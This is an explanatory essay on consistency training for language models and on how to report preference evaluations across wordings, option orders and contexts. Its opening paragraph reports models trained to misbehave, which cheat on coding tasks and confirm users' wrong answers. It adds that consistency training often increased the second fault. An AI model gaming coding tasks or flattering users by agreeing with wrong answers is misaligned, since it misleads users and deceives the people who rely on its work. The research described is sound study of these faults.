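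Training for agreement can also strengthen a fault that is already consistent. Africa and Mani applied seven methods to models they had trained to misbehave. The training usually reduced some faults, such as cheating on coding tasks, but more often increased the tendency to confirm users' wrong answers. Depending on the method, this tendency fell in only 12% to 42% of runs.

What consistency training removes depends on which differences developers treat as irrelevant, and some descriptions of the goal are very broad. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) lists "surrounding context" alongside framing and style as things that shouldn't change a model's behaviour. If a developer took that literally and counted the type of task as context, the training would remove an assistant's preference for brevity in code reviews along with its sensitivity to phrasing.

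Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a way to avoid this. They write a consistency rule as a relation between prompts that requires a relation between responses:

if R(x₁, x₂), then S(y₁, y₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are prompts, and y₁ and y₂ are the responses. If R means "these are paraphrases" and S means "these say the same thing", the rule penalises sensitivity to wording. But R could also mean "the first is a code review and the second is an essay", and S could mean "the first response is shorter". Training on both rules would protect the conditional preference while removing noise. Pres and colleagues give terse and detailed styles as an example of responses that should stay the same within a class of prompts and change predictably between classes. They don't want models to be perfectly consistent and acknowledge a risk of "harmful rigidity". The main limitation is that developers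 have to write the rules, so the training would protect only the conditions they thought of.

### What to report instead of one score

An evaluation should report how often the model chooses each option in each context, with an error estimate that reflects the number of wordings as well as the number of samples. It should report separately how much the answers vary with wording, with option order, and between repeats of the same prompt. It should also report the result for the worst context, as long as the researchers use one set of answers to identify that context and another to measure it.

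Researchers should also say before the test which differences between prompts they consider relevant, and why. Gu and colleagues could have listed the number of people the car would hit as relevant and the wording of the medical treatment as irrelevant. Other people will disagree about some cases, such as the role a model is playing, so researchers should publish the results for every prompt and let readers regroup them. If researchers find a condition only after seeing the answers, they should label it a guess until it predicts choices in new cases.

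Researchers should count "Depends", "Equal Preference" and refusals separately, and report how many decisive answers remain for any ranking. If they compare a model's choices with its stated principle, they should first ask the model about exceptions to that principle. Tests of consistency training should include information the model ought to use as well as cues it ought to ignore.

A good result also needs some caution. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) points out that tests of this kind are better at detecting failures than at certifying success. A model that gives the same answer to ten paraphrases may change it for the eleventh, so the report should describe the variations the researchers tried.

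If readers need a single figure, a useful one would be how often someone who knows the context can predict the model's choice when the wording and option order are new. This figure would be high both for an assistant that always prefers brevity and for one that prefers it only in code reviews. A figure near 50% could mean noise or indifference, so it should appear with a check of whether a small improvement to one option changes the choice.
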